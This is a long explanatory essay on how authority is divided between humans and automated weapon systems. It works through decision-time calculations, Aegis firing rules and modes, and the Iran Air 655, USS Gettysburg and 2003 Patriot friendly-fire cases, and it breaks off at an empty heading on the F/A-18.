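# Command and control of AI-enabled weapons: dividing authority between machine speed and human oversight

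## Who decides what between detecting a target and firing

Command and control is a military commander's authority over forces, together with the people, procedures and systems used to exercise it. Armed forces now use software in command and control. Some of it, usually called an AI decision-support system, finds targets in radar or camera data, ranks them and recommends attacks, but does not fire. Other software is part of an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from the decision to attack to the weapon's effect.

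If a person must approve every shot, the approval may come after the incoming missile has hit, but without that approval the weapon may fire at an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and fire again before anyone notices. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may outpace the people who are supposed to check it, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Pentagon is also concerned about humans being too slow. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, writing that the speed of future war may require American forces to adopt completely autonomous systems, while also warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg News report.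 Both concerns can be right because they fit different situations, and much of the argument goes wrong when people apply the case for speed in one situation to another.

### Command as distinct from control

Command sets the purpose of an operation and the conditions under which it starts, while control changes those conditions as events unfold. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reads the official American definition this way and notes that it leaves open who, or what, performs each function.

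Suppose a frigate is about to escort merchant ships through a strait. The captain has rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom the crew may use force. The captain exercises command by deciding, before the ship enters the strait, what it may shoot at, in which sector and on whose order. When an airliner strays from its usual route two hours later, the captain closes part of the sector to fire, which is an act of control.

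Command can happen hours before any target appears, so the weapons' speed does not limit it. Control requires a person who notices that circumstances have changed and a working way to enter new limits into the system before the next shot. Removing human approval at the moment of firing therefore leaves command in place but may remove most of the control.

The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke dealt with battlefields too large for one man to oversee by giving his subordinates general directives instead of detailed orders and encouraging them to think for themselves. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces this history. Setting limits for a weapon in advance resembles Moltke's approach, except that in a situation the limits don't cover, the weapon can only do what its designers provided for, while a lieutenant can work out what the general would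 have wanted.

### The steps of an engagement

The steps in an engagement are detecting, tracking, identifying, deciding, firing and assessing. The US Army's *ATP 3-60* lists similar steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) uses the same terms for targets that come up during an operation. A designer can assign each step to a person or a machine, more or less independently of the others.

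Detection means picking out a real object from sensor noise. Radar software does this with a threshold, and whoever sets it trades missed missiles against false alarms. Tracking links successive detections of the same object to estimate its position, course and speed. Software does this well when the radar returns are clean, but less well when two aircraft cross paths.

Identifying a target is harder than detecting it. A machine can compare heat, shape, movement or speed with a stored profile of the target. It can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio interrogation that friendly aircraft answer with a code. An aircraft that does not answer may still be friendly, because its transponder may be broken. A person may know things that the machine does not, such as that a patrol is due back in ten minutes. NATO allies do not fully agree on where identification belongs in the targeting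 process. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Italy maintained that forces should obtain positive identification during a mission only for dynamic targets, which arise while an operation is under way. It placed identification in the "fix" step, before tracking.

The decision to fire has at least two parts, whether to attack and which weapon to use. Crews of American destroyers in the Red Sea often had only seconds for both, CBS News reported, and could be deciding whether to fire a missile costing as much as $4 million at a drone costing about $10,000. Software can recommend a weapon while an officer decides whether to attack, or the officer can order the attack and let the software choose the weapon. A person may also give permission to fire and let a machine choose the moment. A person or machine then has to assess whether the shot worked, a step that attracts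 little attention but determines whether the system shoots again.

American policy lets a machine do much of this while a person still formally chooses the target. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones selected, decide when to fire and steer itself onto the target. The operator only has to select the individual targets or the specific group. A person may therefore control only one of the six steps, or part of one, and everything that person knows about the target may come from the software that found it.

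The same definition covers "fire and forget" missiles, whose seekers switch on after launch. The operator has selected a particular target, but the seeker homes on whatever it finds in its field of view, so the missile may hit something the operator did not choose. The directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the intended target is in view.

Richard and colleagues see a further shift in newer systems, where AI agents decide which sensors and databases to query. In their view, this gives the agents a share of the decision, because the choice of sources determines what information the commander has to reason with. Organisations often hand over that share without explicitly choosing to. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, claim that this already happens in intelligence and surveillance work, where options picked by software narrowed what people considered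 before any human review began. They give no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because an officer cannot choose an option that the software never showed.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels dominate the public debate. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks by itself once activated, and nobody can intervene in time.

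A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop against a slow drone but, with the same console and training, may be out of the loop against a fast missile because there is too little time to intervene. These labels are not agreed legal categories, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026); actual human control depends on the system's design, how forces deploy it and whether the operator can intervene before the engagement.

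The meaning of "human in the loop" also shifts. The revised American targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, describes human-in-the-loop systems as those "in which a human initiates actions", which is different from approving an action that software has proposed. When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions are critical.

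Two systems with the same label can differ in how many engagements one approval covers. An operator may approve each missile separately or approve fire on a whole raid at once. Under the Department of Defense's directive, either can count as an operator's selection, provided that the group is a particular one, such as a certain flight of enemy aircraft or a certain formation of tanks. Choosing only a model of tank does not qualify, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model and attacks what it finds counts as autonomous.

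Advance authorisation is human approval of a class of engagements, within stated limits, before any particular target appears. For example, a captain might authorise the ship to fire, until six in the evening, on anything that approaches from the north below a certain height and above a certain speed. The captain has judged only a description, so the ship may fire on objects that fit it but that the captain did not have in mind. Annett and Giordano describe a general pattern in which human judgement moves earlier, into design and authorisation, as autonomy rises, and deliberation at the point of action is lost.

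The captain's order expired at a set time. Permission to fire into a sector can be sound at noon, when the airspace is empty, but reckless by three, when the airliners are back. If the permission has no expiry time, someone has to remember to withdraw it. The American directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended.

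Oversight also depends on what the approver can see. An operator who has only a red symbol and a confidence score is in the loop but has no means of noticing a wrong identification. An operator who has the video, the track history, the IFF result and a minute to look at them could notice the error, but may still miss it through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led the person to reject it. Richard and colleagues conclude that the presence of an operator is not enough to assume oversight. They argue that opaque, changing systems that pass work on to other software reduce the operator's understanding and the time available to step in. However, they base this argument on the properties of the systems and leave the testing of human supervisors to later research.

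The labels also don't specify the default state, which is what the system does when nobody answers, the link fails or the data are uncertain. Suppose an operator does not respond to a prompt within the ten seconds allowed. The attack requires the operator's approval only if the weapon then holds fire; if it fires, the operator had only a veto. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must end it or get further input from the operator. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition, since replaced, also covered lost links to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If the link degraded or failed, the system was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Holding fire is the obvious safe default for a drone over a town, where the result is usually a missed target, but a ship under attack may be lost if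 its weapons hold fire.

### How many seconds are left

Whether a person can approve each engagement depends partly on how much time is left to decide after subtracting the time needed for detection, tracking and the weapon's flight. A sea-skimming missile, for example, leaves little time because the curve of the Earth hides it until late in its approach.

Assume a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m. A standard approximation for the radar horizon, in kilometres, is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres, which allows for the normal bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. That gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. Assume also that the radar picks up the missile the moment it clears the horizon, that the system needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track, and that the missile flies straight at the ship at constant speed. The interceptor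 must meet it 5 km out and takes 5 seconds to get there. Then:

decision time = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover the 23 km between horizon and interception | 77 s | 27 s |
| Less tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less interceptor flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Decision time | about 60 s | about 12 s |

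The slower missile flies a little below the speed of sound, which leaves a trained officer a minute to look at the track, check the IFF result, perhaps make a radio call, and approve. The faster one flies at about two and a half times the speed of sound and leaves twelve seconds. Some of that time goes on noticing the alarm, so the officer can probably do little more than confirm or stop what the system already proposes. A missile flying at about 1,500 m/s leaves the officer no time to decide. These are round figures for illustration and do not describe any particular missile or ship.

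The twelve seconds also apply only to one missile and one shot. If four such missiles arrive together and one officer approves each interception in turn, the officer has three seconds for each. If the crew wants time for a second shot and needs three seconds to see whether the first has missed, the first interception must take place almost 12 km out. The interceptor needs nearly 12 seconds to get there, which leaves about minus three seconds for the decision, so the crew must either fire two interceptors at once or rely on one.

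Designers can recover some of the time. A radar at 40 m detects the same missile at about 35 km, which raises the twelve seconds to about twenty. Cutting the tracking time from ten seconds to four would instead raise the twelve to eighteen. Simonetti and Tripodi expect gains of this second kind. They think automation will speed up observing, making sense of the situation and acting, and that this will directly benefit the decision, which will still require a human on the loop. The decision benefits only if the commander uses the saved seconds to deliberate rather than to fire earlier.

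Crews have had similarly little time in combat, though against a different weapon. In 2023 and 2024, Yemen's Houthi movement fired anti-ship ballistic missiles at shipping in the Red Sea. These missiles descend from a great height, so the time available to respond depends mainly on their speed and much less on the horizon. The captain of the destroyer USS Carney told reporters that dealing with one took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, according to Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. He seems to have meant the whole sequence, which would leave less time for the decision alone. Task & Purpose reported that within those seconds the crew had to detect the missile, determine whether it was inbound, and decide how to engage it. Neither account separates what the sailors did from what the ship's systems did.

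Advance authorisation is most justified in this situation, because the captain has time to consider the class of targets beforehand but no time to consider each target. American policy allows for this. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of most autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised ones that defend ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fire at objects, not people.

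### When the enemy sets no deadline

The 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* separates deliberate targeting, which handles planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets of opportunity. A headquarters in a building that analysts have watched for three weeks is a planned target. It is not approaching anyone, so there is no missile speed to divide by in the formula, and the staff can take another day to check who lives on the upper floors. Waiting may still be risky if the officers inside are about to leave or an offensive starts at dawn, but the commander, unlike the captain of the ship, has time to weigh that risk against the risk of a mistake.

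A mobile rocket launcher is an intermediate case. It may drive away, so the time to decide is limited, but there are usually minutes or hours, and nobody knows exactly how long.

Extra time also creates a risk that the identification will be out of date when the strike happens. A building that housed soldiers in spring may house families in autumn. A long delay between choosing a target and striking it makes the strike safer only if someone uses that time to check the target again.

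Annett and Giordano propose adjusting autonomy to the mission, with deeper human involvement where the risk is high and more autonomy, under safeguards, where time is short. This works well enough for the building, where it points to a slow human decision. It gives no clear answer for the ship, where the risk is high and time is short. The calculation for the ship cannot justify haste over the building. When an officer has only seconds to approve a strike on a house, the reason is usually that the target list is long and headquarters wants to get through it quickly, and headquarters can change both.

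## Firing rules set in advance on Aegis warships

The captain of an American warship with the Aegis combat system can enter an advance authorisation into the ship's computer. Aegis connects the ship's radar to its weapons and gives the crew one set of controls for all of them. The US Navy fielded it in 1983, and more than eighty of its warships carried it by the time Paul Scharre described how crews use it in *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis among the weapons with autonomous functions that armed forces have fielded for decades.

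These firing rules don't require modern machine learning. Autonomous weapons of this generation often run deterministic software, as an interview in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* explains, so the same input always produces the same output. An officer can work out from a written rule what the ship will do, provided the radar and other sensors supply correct data.

### Writing a doctrine statement

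Each rule is a short program that the Navy calls a doctrine statement, although "doctrine" elsewhere in the armed forces means published guidance on how to fight. The statement specifies how the ship's Command and Decision computer handles a track (an object the radar is following) that has certain properties. These can include speed, altitude, direction, range and the reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation.

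Here is an invented statement with invented numbers:

> If a track is flying faster than 250 m/s and below 60 m, is within 10 degrees of a course straight at the ship, is less than 30 km away, and gives no IFF reply, fire on it without waiting for approval.

Suppose the radar picks up an enemy missile and, a little later, a friendly fighter returning from a raid, flying fast and low.

| Condition | Enemy missile | Friendly fighter |
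|---|---|---|
| Faster than 250 m/s | 290 m/s: met | 260 m/s: met |
| Below 60 m | 6 m: met | 50 m: met |
| Within 10 degrees of a course at the ship | 1 degree: met | 7 degrees: met |
| Closer than 30 km | 26 km: met | 24 km: met |
| No IFF reply | No reply: met | Valid reply: not met |
| Result | The ship fires | The ship does not fire |

Only the IFF reply keeps the ship from attacking the fighter. If the fighter's transponder or the ship's interrogator fails, the fighter meets all five conditions and the ship attacks it. The captain could reduce this risk by excluding the direction from which friendly aircraft return, but then the computer would also hold fire on a missile from that direction, and the crew would have to deal with it manually.

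A crew starts preparing its statements months before it sails. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the coming missions, the region and intelligence about likely enemies, then recommends statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles behave differently. Scharre contrasts this with the Army's Patriot air-defence system in 2003, whose operators chose from a handful of modes that other people had written years earlier.

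Only the captain may activate a statement, unless the captain delegates this authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who is in charge of the watch. Pete Galluch, the Navy captain who ran the Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, told Scharre that he had sailed the Gulf for months at a time with no statement active. He kept them ready, because activation takes only seconds. For an attack by more missiles than the crew could handle, he would group his statements so that one button activated them all. Statements in a group can overlap, so the crew has to check beforehand how they behave together.

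When the ship reaches a new region, the crew switches the statements on with the weapons disabled and checks whether anything in the area would have caused the ship to fire. The crew may find, for example, that aircraft on a local air route meet one of the conditions. But this tests the statements only against peacetime traffic, and Scharre warns that wartime conditions will differ. For instance, a fighter may fly home fast and low only when it is being chased.

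### Four settings and a key

Aegis has four settings for an attack. They differ in how much of the firing solution (the calculation that gets a missile to its target) the computer prepares, and in whether a person must be involved before the system fires.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Choose the target, work through the firing solution and fire |
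| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Complete the process, decide and fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Take a positive action before the missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the engagement and fires on any track that meets the statement | Nothing, but can stop the engagement |

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop, and only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. The captain can use several settings at once, such as Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, because cruise missiles give less warning.

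Scharre watched Galluch's team run through these settings in a simulator. Firing by hand took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and in Auto-Special the interceptor launched after what he describes as a handful of heartbeats. In the earlier calculation, a crew had about a minute to respond to the subsonic missile and twelve seconds to respond to the supersonic one. A practised crew might therefore just manage to fire by hand at the subsonic missile, but not at the supersonic one.

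Aegis ships also have a physical control called the Fire Inhibit Switch. When a sailor inserts the key, a red light comes on. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and enables the weapons. No voltage can reach the launchers while the light is red or the key is out, regardless of the software's output. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered otherwise, then turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In another run, the crew let the computer fire a missile, then pressed a button to destroy it in flight.

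With the key at red, Auto-Special still has a human in the loop, because nothing leaves the ship until an officer acts. Once the key is at green, the officer can only intervene. The switch controls all the ship's weapons together, so an officer who turns it to protect an airliner also leaves the ship unable to fire at a missile arriving at the same moment. It would be better to stop only the engagement against the airliner, if there is time to find it. The button that destroys a missile in flight helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the missile hits.

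Scharre took the crew's handling of the key as proof that they did not trust the automation, and he found this reassuring. Their behavior is good evidence of how the Navy trains people, but the sailors faced one simulated target at a time, knew it was coming, and had their commander beside them. The Navy keeps Auto-Special for mass attacks, in which an officer can hardly turn the key back after every shot.

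### Command by negation

American naval officers already work together in a way that resembles Auto-Special. For centuries the commander of a naval force coordinated its ships centrally. As battles became faster, directing individual ships left the commander little attention for anything else, so in the 1980s the US Navy developed command by negation, in which a subordinate reports an action and goes ahead unless a superior forbids it. For example, the officer responsible for a carrier group's air defence does not need the admiral's permission for each shot. The admiral follows the reports and steps in when something looks wrong.

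Aegis entered service in the same decade, and its Auto-Special mode has the same default: the attack proceeds unless someone objects. It is hard to say how much the practice shaped the software and how much both were responses to faster missiles. But officers who treated a superior's silence as consent probably found it easier to accept a computer that worked the same way.

A superior's silence is a safeguard only if the superior has heard the report, understood it and had time to object. A lieutenant who is unsure can repeat the report or wait for an answer. The computer goes ahead when the track meets the conditions, even though the officer who is supposed to object may be looking at a different part of the screen. Only that officer can notice that the track is not what the captain had in mind when approving the statement.

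### Why a captain might let the ship fire

Short decision times and small watch crews are both reasons to delegate. Galluch told Scharre that he wanted people involved as much as possible and that firing by hand works well against one or two threats. But a watch has only ten or twelve people. If they are also controlling fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter while cruise missiles come in from different angles, he said, "You can miss things coming in." An officer can't exercise judgement over a missile they never notice, so in that case a rule the captain approved in port gives more control than a person at the console.

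Anti-ship missiles are also easy to describe, because very little else flies straight at a warship at close to the speed of sound, a few metres above the sea. The captain can therefore define the target using measurements that radar takes well, and the computer does not have to judge anyone's intent.

The crew is also defending its own ship. This gives it a right to use force that it would not have over a distant building, and the people who set the rule will be aboard if it fails. But it also biases the rule toward firing, because the crew may die if the rule is too narrow, whereas a rule that is too broad will probably kill other people. Captains in the Gulf in 1988 had a recent example of the first kind of failure, since two missiles from an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark a year earlier and killed thirty-seven sailors. After that attack, the Navy's commanders received revised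 rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before they fired.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Within about seven minutes the Vincennes had shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Its captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire because he believed an F-14 fighter was attacking his ship.

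The ship's computers had recorded their data on magnetic tape, so a Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the system's measurements with what people had said.

| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, the civilian mode | Mode II, a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending, in the last half minute before the order |
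| Speed | 400 to 475 miles per hour | The speed of a fighter |

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the altitudes in the endorsement that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attached to Fogarty's findings. The Los Angeles Times reported Fogarty's range for the speed in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* and the crew's impression of it in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the tapes show that the airliner continuously sent its civilian code, 6760.

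The wrong IFF reading probably came from the range gate, which the operator had to move by hand. The gate limits the interrogator to replies from a chosen band of distances. The operator had set it over Bandar Abbas, and it stayed there as the airliner flew out to sea. Crowe thought the military reply might have come from another aircraft, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states that it came from one on the ground at the airfield.

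Aegis had also picked up the civilian reply soon after take-off, but the officer coordinating air defence accepted the military one because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. As a precaution, the officer had a sailor check the published timetable for an airliner. The sailor found none, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones, and the flight was late.

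Nobody has explained the altitude error. The ranges and altitudes that reached Captain Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the sailor serving as tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire. Three other members of the watch supported the report, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were relying on what they heard the coordinator say, Rogers had only one independent judgment that the aircraft was descending.

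Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft. He needed to act before it came much closer than ten miles, because an F-14 might then have been able to hit the ship with a missile. But this deadline existed only if the aircraft was an attacker. An airliner would have flown past, and waiting would have done no harm. The time limit that justified acting on a doubtful identification therefore depended on that same identification. This would not be true of a sea-skimming missile, which leaves a captain only a few seconds whatever he believes it is.

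Crowe argued that the mistakes had not been decisive. An attacker could send a civilian transponder reply, or none at all, as Iranian F-4 fighters had done that April. An aircraft nine miles away could attack even from 13,000 feet. This one had come from a military airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. In his view, Rogers had no other prudent course.

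Crowe was not impartial, however. In his first public account, he had said the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty's investigation contradicted all three claims. A report that the aircraft was climbing could also have been a reason to hold fire for a few more seconds or ask someone to check. But Crowe was right that no single reading could prove the aircraft was civilian.

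Scharre believes that the computer might have done better, because a well-made doctrine statement should not let the system fire on an aircraft that is following an airline route and sending a civilian reply. The invented statement above describes sea-skimming missiles, so it would certainly not have covered Iran Air 655, which was about 4,000 m up, flying slower than 250 m/s and answering IFF. But a captain who feared an attack by aircraft would have set a much higher ceiling, and if he shared Crowe's view that a civilian reply proves nothing, he might have left IFF out of the statement. The computer would then have read every number correctly and fired anyway. Automation could have removed the altitude error, but the rule would still have rested on the captain's assumption.

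The displays made the altitude error easier to commit. Crowe wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate, but he recommended exploring a way for the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He also wanted vital information displayed separately from other data so that the captain did not have to look back and forth between displays. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced display changes and psychological testing for operators. Nobody was disciplined.

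### The Gettysburg and the two Super Hornets

The Navy put a great deal of money and training into avoiding another such disaster. Scharre wrote that nearly thirty years had passed without a similar incident, even with Aegis ships at sea all over the world. He credited crews who watched the automation closely and learned from near misses, but he doubted that these habits would work as well in war, where situations are new and an enemy is trying to confuse the crew.

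On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American aircraft had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time, the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. Both crew members of the first jet ejected just before it was hit, and survived. The second missile missed the other jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

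Here too, a captain decided to shoot. The Navy's investigation, released with heavy redactions in December 2025, found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor joint training, poor cohesion and a failure of people on the cruiser to challenge one another. It leaves out the equipment, which takes up a good part of the investigation.

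The equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the radio network over which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions, kept dropping out. On the evening of the shootdown it was down for about three hours, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), but it came back more than two hours before the cruiser fired. The IFF system was worse, failing intermittently in several ways and sometimes showing out-of-date replies, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was also faulty. The returning jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown".

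The IFF problem was partly a software fault, and a Navy officer told reporters that it existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. On any ship with this fault, an IFF condition in a doctrine statement gave less protection than the captain who approved it would have supposed.

The crew had had little training with the rest of the group. The Aviationist reports that a shortage of tankers on the American east coast had cut a ten-day exercise with the whole group to two days. The Gettysburg had sailed with the group for only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and had been back in the Red Sea for about three days. It took no part in planning that night's strikes. Members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond, so they lacked the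 knowledge to question an "unknown" track near the carrier when jets were landing.

There were also failures of command. The group had not fully approved its air-defence briefing or sent it to every unit. Nobody had properly reported the equipment faults up the chain of command, and according to The War Zone, the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was down. The captain had been surprised that strike jets were now defending the group against drones and had called his superiors to voice concern, but by the end he had, in the investigators' words, "low situational awareness". Air Force Times also quotes the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, as admitting that he had failed to assess the combined risk of all these problems.

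Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. A sailor can hardly discount a display if nobody has told him it is broken, so although this looks like automation bias, the stronger criticism is of the people who knew about weeks of IFF failures and let the watch go on as if the system worked. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the system had the right data but the crew reported something else.

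Command by negation should have caught the error, or at least limited it. The investigation found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not speak up forcefully, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. It also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. Someone had said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

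Air Force Times reports that both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. To stop the second one, somebody had to hear that call, work out which ship was firing at whom, and get an order through in about a minute. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went out, but people ignored them or did not hear them. A superior's veto was much more useful earlier in the evening, when the admiral's staff could still have asked whether the cruiser's IFF worked and whether its crew knew that jets were returning.

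A jet preparing to land flies far slower than 250 m/s, so under the invented statement the computer would not have fired on either Super Hornet, even with no IFF reply. But it would not have fired on the Houthis' slow drones either. A captain who wants the computer to fire on drones has to lower the speed threshold, and the statement then also covers aircraft on their way to the carrier, with little besides the IFF reply to tell them apart from drones. A single drone is slow enough for the crew to identify and shoot at by hand, so there is little reason to delegate. If dozens arrived together, there would again be a reason to use Auto-Special, but the ship's own aircraft would then be flying among the targets.

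## Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot does for the US Army much of what Aegis does for the Navy. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and it reports to a battalion headquarters. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Another American jet attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

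Crews can run Patriot in two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly jets don't fly that high, but many fly where Patriot searches for targets, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles that came too fast for an operator to handle each step. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that by 2002 an Army manual had made automatic mode the default.

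Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A crew would therefore fire at a friendly jet only if the system had labelled something a missile, as it did both times.

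### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile was heading straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF, got no reply, and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

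The crew had about a minute to decide, the same time the ship's officer had against the slower missile in the earlier calculation, and little information to go on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal reported that they were also monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

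The Patriot computer's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. They covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land also fit them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq.

IFF should still have prevented the shot. The Tornado's encrypted mode, Mode 4, had passed a check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also could not interrogate the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes, possibly owing to the poor link to headquarters. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but Mode 1 would also have failed if the power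 failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The crew could have waited for the Tornado to change its flight path, which it was about to do, and the computer would then probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed their radar while they waited. As on the Vincennes, the crew had to decide quickly only if the identification was right.

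American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but listed those rules among the causes. The crew had approved the launch, so a human was in the loop, but the approval added almost nothing to the computer's assessment.

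### The F-16

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board states that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, dates the incident to 25 March.

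It is unclear how the software had classified the F-16 or how close the battery was to firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to see the track, and the system had no human oversight during the shelling. However, this account rests on a single unsourced report.

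The pilot and the battery lacked a key safeguard, a quick way to reach each other. Patriot radars had been locking on to friendly jets often enough to frighten their crews. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes an account of aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard, drop chaff to confuse the radar, and call a radar plane to get the battery to break its lock. A pilot who expects a missile within seconds may not want to rely on a message relayed by another aircraft.

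### The F/A-18

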